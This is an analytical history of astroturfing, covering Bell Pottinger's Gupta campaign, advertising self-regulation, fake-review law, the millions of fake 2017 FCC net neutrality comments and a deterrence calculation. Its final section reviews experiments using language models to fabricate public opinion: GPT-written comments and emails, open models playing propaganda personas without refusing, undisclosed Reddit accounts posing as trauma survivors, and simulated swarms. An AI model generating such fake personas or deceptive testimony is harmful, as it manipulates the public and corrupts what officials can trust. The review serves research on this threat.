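The evidence of fake accounts was considerable. The African Network of Centers for Investigative Reporting counted 220,431 tweets from the pro-Gupta campaign between July 2016 and July 2017, according to HuffPost's *Bell Pottinger*. TimesLIVE's *Meet the real-life commanders of the Guptas' fake news army* (2017) reports that the network tweeted about the National Treasury and the Reserve Bank 41,515 times, but only 10,810 times about white monopoly capital, the slogan that made Bell Pottinger notorious. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism separately found that dozens of accounts pushing the slogan had copied the names, pictures and biographies of real Twitter users.

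Herbert Smith Freehills reported seeing no evidence that Bell Pottinger's team used bots or told others to use them. But it found that the team was "primarily responsible" for devising the emancipation campaign and for its social media and press content (TimesLIVE, *Report fingers Bell Pottinger in 'white monopoly capital' campaign*, 2017). The content included a blog and a Twitter account, neither of which seems to have had many followers.

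These findings are compatible. The journalists showed that someone ran fake accounts, and one researcher traced the bots to India, but they could not establish that Bell Pottinger was involved. Haffajee, in *Decoding The Bell Pottinger Findings*, guessed that the Guptas had hired somebody else to run the accounts. This is plausible, and it would mean that the agency supplied the message while a contractor it may never have dealt with ran the fake accounts.

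The review also had limits. The lawyers went through 45,000 documents, but they were working for Bell Pottinger and could rely only on what they obtained. The agency published their findings but not the full report. Daily Maverick noted that one member of the account team refused a more detailed second interview. The lawyers' failure to find instructions is therefore some evidence that the agency gave none, but not very strong evidence.

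Detection (*d* in the notation of the first section) was high, and proof of who paid (*q*) was close to zero. The Bureau said of bot networks in general that tracing the accounts is fairly easy but identifying the customer is hard. PRCA had no power to demand records from Twitter, a contractor in India or the Guptas, which may be why its committee kept to matters it could settle from the agency's own documents and admissions.

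### What finished the firm

Bell Pottinger went into administration, a British form of insolvency protection, within about a week of its expulsion. The order of events suggests that the expulsion did not cause the collapse, because large clients, including the banks HSBC and Investec, had already cut ties, according to City AM's *Ex-Bell Pottinger chief vows to contest potential boardroom ban*. Polity's *UK case against Bell Pottinger partners involved in Gupta PR campaign dropped* (2023) also reports that clients began to leave before the PRCA acted.

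PRCA membership itself was not worth much. Bell Pottinger had paid about £15,000 for it the year before. Responding to the ruling, the agency promised to follow PRCA's code voluntarily, "in common with those of our major competitors who are not corporate members". The remark was self-serving, but some leading firms were outside PRCA and evidently doing good business. The Conversation pointed out that an expelled agency could legally keep working, even in South Africa.

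Publicity alone is not a full explanation either, because Bell Pottinger had survived plenty of it. In 2011 undercover reporters from the Bureau, posing as agents of the Uzbek government, filmed its executives boasting of "dark arts" and of access to the prime minister. PRCA accepted the agency as a member two years later. In 2016 the Bureau revealed that the Pentagon had paid Bell Pottinger $500 million for covert propaganda in Iraq, and the agency survived that too. The Gupta affair differed because the agency had admitted fault and its clients had South African customers, staff or investors to answer to. A bank with business in South Africa would take a risk and gain nothing by keeping an agency accused of stirring up racial hatred.

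The expulsion probably sped up the agency's failure, since it gave hesitant clients an official reason to leave and made it harder to find a buyer. The British government later gave the expulsion some weight in its case against the agency's former partners, alleging that the campaign had contributed "in part" to the failure after PRCA ended the membership, according to R3's summary, *Re Bell Pottinger LLP* (2021). But if nobody had leaked the emails, PRCA would have had little to rule on and the clients would have had no reason to leave.

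In that case, the government tried to punish individuals. In September 2020 the business secretary asked the High Court to disqualify Henderson and two colleagues on the account, Victoria Geoghegan and Nick Lambert, from running companies for up to 15 years. Geoghegan and Lambert argued that the law did not apply to them because they had not sat on the management board. In March 2021 the judge disagreed and let the case go ahead. Two years later the Insolvency Service dropped it, saying it was no longer in the public interest. By then all three were working in public relations. PRCA's five-year bar had covered the agency and any company formed out of it, but the agency's people could still join as individuals.

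### British advertising

British advertising is a much better case for self-regulation. The industry set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962, and the ASA still judges advertisements against a code written by advertisers, agencies and media owners. The code requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements and forbids companies to pose as consumers, so part of it deals with the same deception as PRSA's rule on front groups.

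A levy of 0.1 per cent on spending on advertising space funds the system, or £1,000 on every £1 million. A separate body collects the levy and doesn't tell the ASA who has paid. The ASA can therefore rule against a large advertiser without losing a subscription, whereas PRCA lost about 1 per cent of its subscription income when it expelled Bell Pottinger.

The ASA's system covers advertisers whether or not they have joined anything, so an advertiser can't resign from it as a publicist could resign from PRSA. If an advertiser ignores a ruling, the ASA's sister body can ask the publishers and other media owners that sell it space to refuse its advertisements. Broadcasters must comply with rulings as a condition of their licences.

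The ASA also looks for breaches itself, so it no longer has to rely largely on complaints. Its software collects online advertisements in bulk and flags likely breaches for staff to check. In 2024 the ASA had nearly 34,000 advertisements changed or withdrawn, more than nine in ten of them through this monitoring. PRSA considered 232 cases in fifty years. The comparison is slightly unfair, since fixing a misleading price claim takes far less work than investigating a front group. A count of corrections also doesn't show what share of advertising is honest.

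The ASA cannot fine anyone, but it can refer an advertiser that refuses to comply to a public authority that can go to court. In 2011 it referred the discount site Groupon to the Office of Fair Trading, then the consumer regulator, after dozens of breaches in a year, and Groupon signed formal undertakings to change its practices. The American nuclear industry's safety body had similar backing from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

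Critics object that the industry pays for the system and writes the rules. Most members of the ASA's council come from outside the industry, which partly answers this objection. Critics also object that a ruling often comes after a campaign has finished, when the advertiser has already benefited. This objection is harder to answer. Without fines, an advertiser that cares little about its reputation may lose only an advertisement it no longer needs. In the first section's formula, *p* is high for ordinary paid advertisements but *F* is often small, and the scheme works best on companies that expect to keep advertising.

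Its record is also much worse on hidden sponsors. Over three weeks in September 2020 the ASA checked about 24,000 Instagram stories by 122 British influencers. Of the stories that were advertising, only 35 per cent were clearly labelled. The ASA then named persistent offenders on its website, and a later check found that a little over half of influencers' advertising was properly disclosed. Influencers post on their own accounts and are paid privately, so no publisher sees an invoice or can refuse the advertisement.

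Most astroturfing is even further from the ASA's reach. Its code excludes press releases and other public relations material, as well as advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. Parliament could widen the scope, but the sanction of refusing advertising space would be harder to reproduce, because a company that sends a council letters from 400 invented residents doesn't buy space from anyone.

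## Prosecutors and fines for fake reviews and fake public comments since 2013

Prosecutors and consumer regulators can fine people who never joined a professional body and compel them to hand over records. In September 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, acted against the trade in fake online reviews. His investigators posed as the owner of a Brooklyn yogurt shop with a reputation problem and asked marketing firms for help, and some offered to write fake reviews. Nineteen companies agreed to stop and to pay a total of more than $350,000, an average of about $18,000 each.

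### The new laws on reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, brought in a Consumer Review Rule in October 2024. The FTC can now take an offender straight to federal court and ask for more than $53,000 per violation, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains. The rule bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, payment for reviews on condition that they are positive, and undisclosed reviews by a company's own managers. It also bans companies from reviewing their own products through seemingly independent sites that they own, a tactic much like using a front group.

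According to DLA Piper (2025), by December 2025 the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, which was against Growth Cave and mainly concerned false earnings claims. Two more cases followed in the spring of 2026. The FTC accused the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller, of having employees post fake reviews and of inventing social media profiles to praise the product. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised local repair businesses that did not exist and gave them five-star reviews.

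Newsroom America reports that the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed in November to pay customers $100 million. The FTC alleged that SHEIN had suppressed negative reviews, but its claims also covered shipping and supply chains, so it is unclear how much of the sum relates to the reviews.

Britain's equivalent is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which has banned fake reviews since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine an offender up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA sent 54 advisory letters about fake reviews in July 2025 and opened its first five formal cases under the act on 27 March 2026, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. The CMA said it had not yet decided whether anyone had broken the law.

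Its first fine under the act was for failing to answer a request for information and did not involve reviews. Euro Car Parks had to pay £473,000 in February 2026, A&L Goodbody reports. The Public Relations Society of America, by contrast, could never make a member's client answer its questions or fine the client for ignoring them.

These laws protect shoppers. The American rule covers reviews of goods and services, so a company risks a penalty under it for inventing a satisfied customer but not for inventing a citizen who writes to a regulator. The best test of what prosecutors can do about invented citizens is a 2017 dispute over internet regulation.

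### Eighteen million fake comments

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking some sites or charging others for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made it a rule in 2015. In the spring of 2017 its new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing the rule and invited public comments, as American agencies usually must.

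More than 22 million arrived. Schneiderman's office began to investigate them that year, and a later attorney general, Letitia James, published the results in May 2021. Nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports. They fell into three groups:

- More than 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded. They carried the names of real people who had not agreed to them.
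- More than 7.7 million came from a 19-year-old student in California who supported net neutrality. He used made-up names and addresses.
- Another 1.6 million or so also supported net neutrality under false identities. Investigators could not find out who sent them.

About 9.3 million fake comments opposed the industry, slightly more than supported it. The student apparently had no client. If so, he invented members of the public but was not astroturfing, while the broadband campaign did both.

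### How the campaign invented consent

Broadband for America, a non-profit run by executives of broadband companies and their trade groups, sponsored the comments and spent $4.2 million on them. According to its planning papers, the aim was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. Law & Crime quotes an email from an industry executive, a former FCC chairman, who wanted Pai to receive the comments "so he can talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

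Broadband for America hired a lobbying firm to collect comments, and the work was passed down to lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. About 80 per cent of the comments were supposed to come from "co-registration" and the rest from ordinary online advertisements. In co-registration, someone entering her name and address to get a discount on children's films, for example, would see an invitation beside the offer to join the campaign against net neutrality. If she accepted, the lead generator would pass on her details and a comment would go to the FCC in her name.

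Almost none of the lead generators asked people for their consent. They took names and addresses they already had and recorded that these people had agreed.

Reporters traced one branch of the chain in detail two years before James did. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* found that Broadband for America had hired Ralph Reed, the political organiser from the Abramoff affair. Media Bridge, a Virginia consultancy that advertised its skill at "overwhelming government agencies", worked under Reed and enlisted LCX Digital, a small Californian advertising agency, to find the commenters. LCX claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people.

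James's investigators concluded that none of them had signed anything. LCX had copied about 1.4 million names from hacked records posted online in 2016, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. It took most of the others, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding the year before.

The reporters checked samples of the email addresses against a public database of data breaches and found that 94 per cent of those in Media Bridge's upload had been in a single breach. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate was a good sign, since most Americans' details have leaked at some point. But no other large batch of comments on the docket had more than half its addresses in that breach. The postal addresses in Media Bridge's upload also matched the breached data, including one with underscores in place of spaces.

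Media Bridge denied any fraud. Reed's lawyer said that Reed's firm had told its vendors to verify people's identities, and that the vendors had assured the firm they did.

### Warnings

Some warnings about LCX predated the campaign. In a 2011 lawsuit, one of the company's founders testified that it was "completely fraudulent" and made all its money by passing off purchased personal data as genuine sign-ups. In early 2017, Texas legislators received more than 17,000 letters in favour of school vouchers from a campaign that had used LCX. One legislator, Drew Springer, got a letter in the name of his predecessor, who said it was fake. Springer then phoned dozens of other supposed senders, and none remembered writing to him. The local district attorney investigated for a year and a half and closed the case without publishing any findings.

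More warnings came while the FCC was still taking comments. Reporters quickly found people who had no idea that comments had been filed in their names, and in May 2017 the campaign group Fight for the Future set up a website where anyone could search for their own name. People whose identities the campaign had used also complained. James counted their complaints among the "red flags" that the industry and its lobbying firm ignored, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality*.

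Shortly before the FCC voted, the project Truth in Public Comments emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters to ask whether they had submitted their comments. Of those who replied about a comment for repealing net neutrality, 88 per cent said no, compared with 4 per cent of those who replied about a comment for keeping it. The survey could detect stolen identities, because their owners could answer the email, but not invented ones, whose addresses didn't exist or had nobody reading them. It therefore missed the student's 7.7 million fake comments for net neutrality. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* was badly wrong to conclude from the survey that nearly all the comments on that side were real.

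The FCC knew about the fake comments but played them down. Schneiderman complained that the agency had given his investigators no substantive help. The FCC's general counsel told him that the fake comments would not affect the outcome because the agency does not decide by "merely tallying the comments". On 14 December 2017, the commissioners voted three to two to repeal the rule.

### Who paid

Three lead generators settled with New York in May 2021 and three more in May 2023. The table takes the 2021 payments from MediaPost, and the comment counts and 2023 payments from Insurance Journal (2023). The last column is the payment divided by the number of comments.

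| Lead generator | Year | Fake comments to the FCC | Paid | Per fake comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2021 | 4.8 million | $3,700,000 | 77 cents |
| React2Media | 2021 | 329,000 | $550,000 | $1.67 |
| Opt-Intelligence | 2021 | 250,000 | $150,000 | 60 cents |
| LCX | 2023 | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID | 2023 | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient | 2023 | 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |

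The six firms' comments total about 9.2 million, more than the 8.5 million James counted, perhaps because Ifficient passed on names from other lead generators and some comments were counted twice. The payments total $5,015,000. Most went to New York, but San Diego's district attorney received $100,000 from LCX and Colorado received $21,250 from Ifficient. Part of the total is disgorgement, the surrender of the proceeds of the fraud.

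Broadband for America, its member companies and their lobbying firm paid no penalties. James found no evidence that the companies or the lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the lead generators' fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law, though she said their conduct raised serious concerns. Her office also criticised the campaign's organisers for hiding the industry's involvement, but the settlements punished only the faking of consent. James probably could not have charged anyone if the lead generators had persuaded 8.5 million real people to sign without telling them who was paying.

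The first section of this history listed proof of who paid as a condition of deterrence. James had that proof in emails and planning papers, but she also needed to prove what the payer knew. Each subcontractor makes that harder, and a sponsor who asks no questions is legally safer than one who checks.

### Working out the deterrent

These figures make it possible to put numbers into the rule that deception stops paying when *p* × *F* exceeds *G*. Take the six lead generators together, and assume the following:

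1. They received the whole $4.2 million that Broadband for America spent, or 49 cents per fake comment.
2. Inventing consent cost them nothing, and recruiting real people would have left them no profit. *G* is therefore the full $4.2 million.
3. *F* is the $5,015,000 they paid. This ignores legal fees, lost clients and the delay of four to six years before they paid it.
4. The settlements punished only the FCC campaign.
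5. The firms value every dollar equally.

The penalties then come to 119 per cent of the campaign's budget for comments, or 59 cents per fake comment. To deter cheating, the chance of being caught, *p*, must be greater than 84 per cent (4.2 ÷ 5.015). A lead generator that put its chance of escaping penalties at one in five or higher could expect to do better by cheating.

The first two assumptions exaggerate the gain, since middlemen kept some of the money and honest work would have earned something. The fourth exaggerates the penalty. James found that the lead generators had also produced more than a million fake comments for other agencies and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to politicians. LCX alone fabricated material for about 900,000 comments to two environmental regulators. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference:

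| Assumption | *G* | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.2 million | 84% |
| The lead generators gained only half of the $4.2 million | $2.1 million | 42% |
| The settlements covered all 13 million fakes, at 49 cents each | $6.4 million | 128%, which is impossible |
| Both changes | $3.2 million | 64% |

The real chance of punishment is unknown but was probably well below any of these figures. The first three firms to settle had worked on more than 100 other campaigns. They were exposed only after an attorney general used subpoenas to investigate the most heavily commented proceeding in the FCC's history. If prosecutors catch one such campaign in ten, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain to remove the expected profit. On the original assumptions, that is $42 million, or $4.94 per comment.

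Higher penalties are harder to collect than to write into law. If each fake comment carried the FTC's $53,000 penalty for a fake review, a one in 100,000 chance of punishment would in theory be enough to deter them, and the total penalty for 8.5 million comments would be $450 billion. A small advertising agency can't pay that, so in practice *F* can't exceed what the agency owns. Lead ID's $30,000 penalty for 1.5 million comments may already reflect this limit.

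The sponsors could have afforded a large penalty, since the three largest broadband companies behind the campaign had a combined market value of about half a trillion dollars. But their penalty, *F*, was zero apart from some bad publicity, so no rate of detection would have deterred them.

### Whether agencies listen to mass comments

How much a sponsor gains from fake comments depends on whether large numbers of comments change what agencies do. The FCC's record suggests that they don't, since in two votes on net neutrality the party with the majority got its way. In 2014, when the agency was considering a net neutrality rule, the conservative group American Commitment submitted nearly 800,000 comments against it and claimed a "landslide". The commission's Democratic majority adopted the rule anyway, by three to two. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao set aside duplicates and form letters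 and estimated that 99.7 per cent of the remaining comments were in favour of keeping the rule. The commission, which by then had a Republican majority, repealed it by three to two.

Wider research mostly supports this. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord took a sample of proposed federal rules and had assistants compare each draft with the final version. They scored each lobbying coalition from −2, if the rule moved sharply against its requests, to 2, if it got most of what it wanted. He found little evidence that coalitions that had organised at least 100 form letters did better than others, after allowing for the agency, the president and the size of the coalition. For business-led coalitions like the broadband industry's, the estimated benefit in one model was 0.45 points, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero.

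Two of his examples show how weak the link is. Environmental groups gathered 943,931 mass comments in support of a water pollution rule and got some of what they asked for. Another environmental coalition gathered none on an air pollution rule and got the same score.

Judge-Lord gives three reasons his method might miss an effect. Agencies may expect a campaign and adjust the draft before anyone comments. A coalition may win a delay instead of a change in the text. And if groups campaign mostly when they expect to lose, campaigns will look less effective than they are.

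Mass comments may also affect rules indirectly, through Congress. Judge-Lord found that legislators were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups had organised mass comments, and that coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. However, legislators sided disproportionately with business, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns.

Comments can also help officials who have already made up their minds. In Brookings' *More than spam?*, Potter studied 359 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2007 and 2014. She thought it impossible to tell from the data whether campaigns changed any of them, but noted that campaigns can give an agency's leaders "the cover they need". In 2011 an official defended a clean air rule before a hostile House committee by citing more than 800,000 supportive comments, about two-thirds of them from organised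 campaigns. Broadband for America's planners also used the word "cover", and they had a chairman who already agreed with them.

This is a more modest service than changing an agency's mind, and its value is hard to estimate, though the industry evidently thought it was worth $4.2 million. Deterrence depends on the sponsor's own estimate of *G*, so better research on rulemaking might reduce demand for fake comments by showing clients how little they get for their money.

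Fake messages do some damage even when they change no rule, because they make officials distrust genuine ones. In February 2018, South Carolina legislators received a flood of emails about the sale of an energy company, from a campaign that had used Media Bridge and LCX. Gary Simrill, the House majority leader, phoned a friend whose name was on one and learned that the friend had not sent it. "It poisoned the well," he told BuzzFeed News, because he now had to wonder whether each email came from someone who needed help. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take genuine mass comments seriously even when a group supplied the wording, since companies also pay professionals to write theirs. That is reasonable, but officials can do so only if they can tell which comments are genuine.

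### Criminal penalties for inventing citizens

Walker (2021), in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*, expected the fines to deter such campaigns for a while at most. Schneier on Security's *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming*, an essay from the same month, proposes stronger measures: criminal penalties for organisations that deliberately fabricate citizens' voices, and liability for businesses that hire such organisations and fail to supervise them.

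The first measure deals with agencies too small to pay a large fine, since their owners can still go to prison. It also fits American free speech law better than most rules on astroturfing. The *McIntyre* decision on anonymous leaflets left states free to punish lies. Signing a stranger's name to a comment is a lie, and prosecutors can prove it by asking the person named. But criminal cases need stronger proof than civil ones, which may be hard to get if several firms handled a list before it reached the agency, because each can blame the one below it.

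The second measure would change more, because companies would no longer benefit from not knowing. According to the essay, nobody can prove what the telecommunications companies knew, but liability would at least give them a reason to find out. The essay also predicts strong political resistance, since powerful interests benefit from the present arrangement.

A fairer objection is that every large campaign collects some bad entries. Media Bridge pointed out that comments from "Star Wars" characters turn up in everybody's data. Mary Cheney, whose consulting firm had hired LCX for the Texas campaign, also argued at first that a few anomalies did not prove fraud. A law that punished a client for each false name would make honest campaigns risky. It would also fall mainly on advocacy groups, which in Potter's data ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry and were much more likely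 to name their sponsor.

A duty to check a sample would prevent most of this. If half the comments on a list are fake and the client reaches ten of the named people at random, the chance that all ten confirm their comments is one in 1,024. Nearly all the comments on LCX's list were fake, so two or three calls would probably have been enough. The check has to include talking to people, though. Cheney's firm looked over the Texas data when the first complaints came in and saw "nothing out of the ordinary", while Springer learned the truth by phone.

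Neither measure would require a sponsor to identify itself, so a client could still recruit real people through a front group. Walker mentions two other ideas that might help, checking commenters' identities and requiring disclosure of spending on grassroots lobbying. The Senate rejected such a disclosure requirement in 2007. James's recommendations, listed in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, include technical barriers to automated bulk submissions and tougher laws against deceptive comments. The identity checks and technical barriers would probably have hindered the student in California too, although he had no client to disclose and had not stolen anyone's name.

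## What experiments show about language models and fake public opinion

Analysts could identify many of the fake net neutrality comments of 2017 by their repetition. One campaign produced 1.3 million comments by swapping near-synonyms in a template. Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that a sentence with three options in each of eight slots has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, but analysts could still find the pattern afterwards. A language model composes each comment separately, so there may be no template to find.

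Since 2019, researchers have tested how much difference language models make to fake public opinion. People often merge three claims: that machine-written text passes as human, that it persuades, and that a fake crowd changes what people believe others think. These claims are distinct, since a letter can pass as human without changing anybody's mind. The first has good experimental support, and the second has some, mostly from laboratories. The best evidence for the third comes from comments written by people rather than machines.

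### Early tests, 2019 and 2020

Weiss ran his own test in October 2019 on a real proposal. Idaho wanted federal permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and anyone could comment online. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 states. It produced 179,034 different comments. He read about 2,000 of them, discarded roughly half, and had a program submit 1,001 over four days. They made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments the government received. The website apparently blocked his computer after 897 had gone through. When the comment period closed, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

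Weiss then asked online workers to tell the machine's comments from the others. The 108 who passed a screening test with obvious examples each judged 20 comments, and their average accuracy was 49.63 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The test favoured the model, since Weiss had picked its better comments and used only comments under 500 characters, which left little room for mistakes. Officials who work on Medicaid might also have done better than online workers.

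The content of the comments may matter more than their number. Many raised loss of coverage or administrative costs, points similar to those that had helped overturn work requirements in court elsewhere. Others included an invented life story, such as 35 years as a social worker. Agencies can set duplicates aside, and Judge-Lord found little sign that form letters change rules, but an agency has to consider relevant points made in separate comments. Weiss withdrew his comments before the decision, so his test couldn't show whether they would have influenced it.

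In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, according to their Brookings article *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the emails, taking left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, wrote the rest after training on the students' examples. Legislators replied to 17.3 per cent of the students' emails and 15.4 per cent of GPT-3's, as Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*.

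The gap in reply rates was statistically significant but small, and it varied by issue. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health. AI-written messages got slightly more replies on education, though that difference could have been due to chance. Their reply rates were about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible. This is a reasonable proxy, but an office can reply out of courtesy and then ignore the email when the bill comes to a vote. The students' emails were also a kind of astroturf, because the students were not writing as real constituents of the 7,200 legislators. GPT-3 was nearly as good as the students at writing as invented constituents, but Kreps and Kriner did not compare either with emails from real ones.

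Some legislators noticed problems. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. Newer models make fewer mistakes like this. Other emails lacked any detail about the district, and a few legislators with small districts said they could spot a fake from the name alone. Knowing the voters still helps, but much less in a congressional district than in a small state legislative district.

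### Cheap personas

An astroturf campaign on social media uses fake personas to speak for its sponsor, and each persona has to keep the same opinions and manner from one discussion to the next. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could do this on ordinary hardware. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used.

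He described eight personas in a few lines each, such as a sarcastic and aggressive person on the far right. Four models then played every persona in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. In each discussion, a model playing a persona wrote one reply to the original post and another to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models refused none of the requests and wrote 11,520 replies in total.

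Another run of a model graded the results, and the typical score for staying in character was between 4.1 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The choice of model made little difference compared with the choice of persona, so a campaign would lose little by using a weaker model that nobody monitors. The extreme personas also became more extreme when challenged. The grading model rated 42 to 64 per cent of their replies to the original post as strongly ideological, depending on the model that wrote them, and 69 to 85 per cent of their replies to a counter-argument.

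The study's main weakness is that no human read the replies. The model that judged them was also a version of one of the four being tested, but favouritism doesn't seem to have distorted the ranking, because that model got the lowest scores for staying in character. A single reply to a stranger is also a limited test of interaction, because a persona that spends six months in a local parents' group has many more chances to contradict itself.

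Olejnik's results suggest that text for fake personas now costs very little, but text was already cheap in some kinds of astroturfing. A language model would have saved the lead generators in the net neutrality campaign almost no money, since the expensive part of their job was getting consent. It would have been more useful to Bonner & Associates, which needed letters that sounded as if they came from different community groups.

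### Persuasion, and the Reddit experiment

Laboratory studies have found that language models can change people's minds, even about deeply held beliefs. Olejnik cites work by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a small open-weight model, after extra training, matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at persuasion in several settings. Conversations dense with information persuaded people most, but the more persuasive models were less accurate.

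People in laboratory experiments have agreed to take part and are paying attention. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test AI-written arguments on people who hadn't agreed, and chose ChangeMyView because its users publicly mark the comments that change their minds. Over several months, their undisclosed AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers also had a model guess the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts and tailor the argument accordingly. Their draft reported that the AI comments changed minds at several times the usual human rate. According to Olejnik's summary, personalised comments did especially well.

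The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and accused the researchers of manipulating people without their consent. The forum required users to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have ruined the test, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know about the danger. The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

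The moderators had the better case on consent. A user who confides in a supposed rape survivor has been deceived about something personal, and the value of the finding doesn't undo that. The finding is also hard to use. Because the study is unpublished, other researchers cannot properly check its comparison with human commenters. People who post on ChangeMyView are unusual in having asked to be persuaded. And since some accounts used invented life stories, it is unclear from the draft how much of the effect came from better arguments and how much from false testimony.

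### Does a fake crowd change minds?

Astroturfing depends heavily on the third claim, because its purpose is to make an opinion look common. The communication researcher Thomas Zerback and his colleagues ran the most direct experiments. In a study published in 2021, they showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments written to look like the views of ordinary readers. The comments shifted participants' opinions and made them less certain of what they had thought. Warning participants beforehand helped only when the warning refuted the specific arguments in the comments, and even then the effect soon wore off. In related work, Zerback and Florian Töpfl found that forged comments can also bias readers' impressions of public opinion.

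These experiments could have been run without AI, so the effect does not depend on it. The researchers also made sure that participants saw the comments, which a real campaign cannot do. To measure the influence of apparent support alone, a researcher would have to keep the argument the same and vary only how many people seem to support it. Otherwise, the argument may be what persuades readers.

Simulations let researchers study large fake crowds without deceiving anyone. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small imitation of Twitter with 50 accounts, all run by the same language model. Ten accounts had instructions to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the candidate's side. In the first version of the experiment, the campaign accounts received only their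 goal. In the second they were also told who their teammates were, and in the third they conferred regularly to agree on strategy.

Knowing their teammates helped the campaigners nearly as much as holding meetings did. In the first version, 82 per cent of the campaigners' re-shares were of each other's posts, compared with 96 per cent in the second and 94 per cent in the third. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can organise themselves once they know who is on their side. But they write in their appendix that the second version's prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination", which makes the finding less surprising.

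The effect on the ordinary accounts was smaller. They re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the first version and 1.19 times in the third. Their comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the audience became no more varied. The team ran each version only three times. Campaigners also made up a fifth of the population, a much larger share than a campaign could expect on a real platform.

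In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) used far more accounts. They put 10,000 simulated civilians on a platform, ran it once with 1,000 campaign accounts and once without, and repeated the pair 13 times. Each civilian had scores from 0 to 10 for attitudes such as trust in Russia. They measured a campaign's effect as the average change in scores with the campaign minus the average change without it.

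| Aim of the campaign | Extra movement toward the aim, on the 0 to 10 scale |
|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 |

The differences were statistically significant, but the simulation partly assumes what it seems to find. Whenever a civilian came across a relevant post, a fixed rule set the change in attitude:

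change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition × the topic's rate of change × direction × confidence

A language model rated persuasiveness, direction and confidence, and the researchers set the rule that turned those ratings into a change of attitude. A simulated civilian who trusts the source and sees a persuasive post therefore changes attitude by design. The rule has no separate term for how many other people seem to agree, which leaves out most of what is distinctive about astroturfing. A larger crowd influences civilians mainly by giving them more posts to see.

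Olejnik and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate persuasion in the real world. They present the simulator as a way to write down assumptions about a campaign and trace the consequences. It can do that, but the published comparison is with no campaign. Regulators, and sponsors choosing between AI and paid human commenters, would want to know how those two compare.

### Swarms and their critics

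The best-known warning about AI swarms is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), which *Science* published in January 2026. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in different voices, adapt to the reactions they get, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. They argue that people judge what is normal partly by what others appear to think. If a swarm posts the same view in many unconnected communities, its members appear independent, and readers give their agreement more weight than it deserves.

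This argument rests on social psychology and on what the components can do. Schroeder and colleagues did not test it and call the harms conditional. One of them, Jonas Kunst, says "we're not predicting outcomes" in the University of British Columbia's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), but adds that coordinated AI lowers the cost of influence.

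Sceptics reply that the main obstacle for propagandists has always been getting people to see their posts and care about them, not the cost of writing them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the predicted flood of AI misinformation did not have the expected effect on the 2024 elections, and that earlier research explains why. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Commercial advertising does a little better, but a 1 per cent increase in spending typically raises sales by only about 0.1 per cent.

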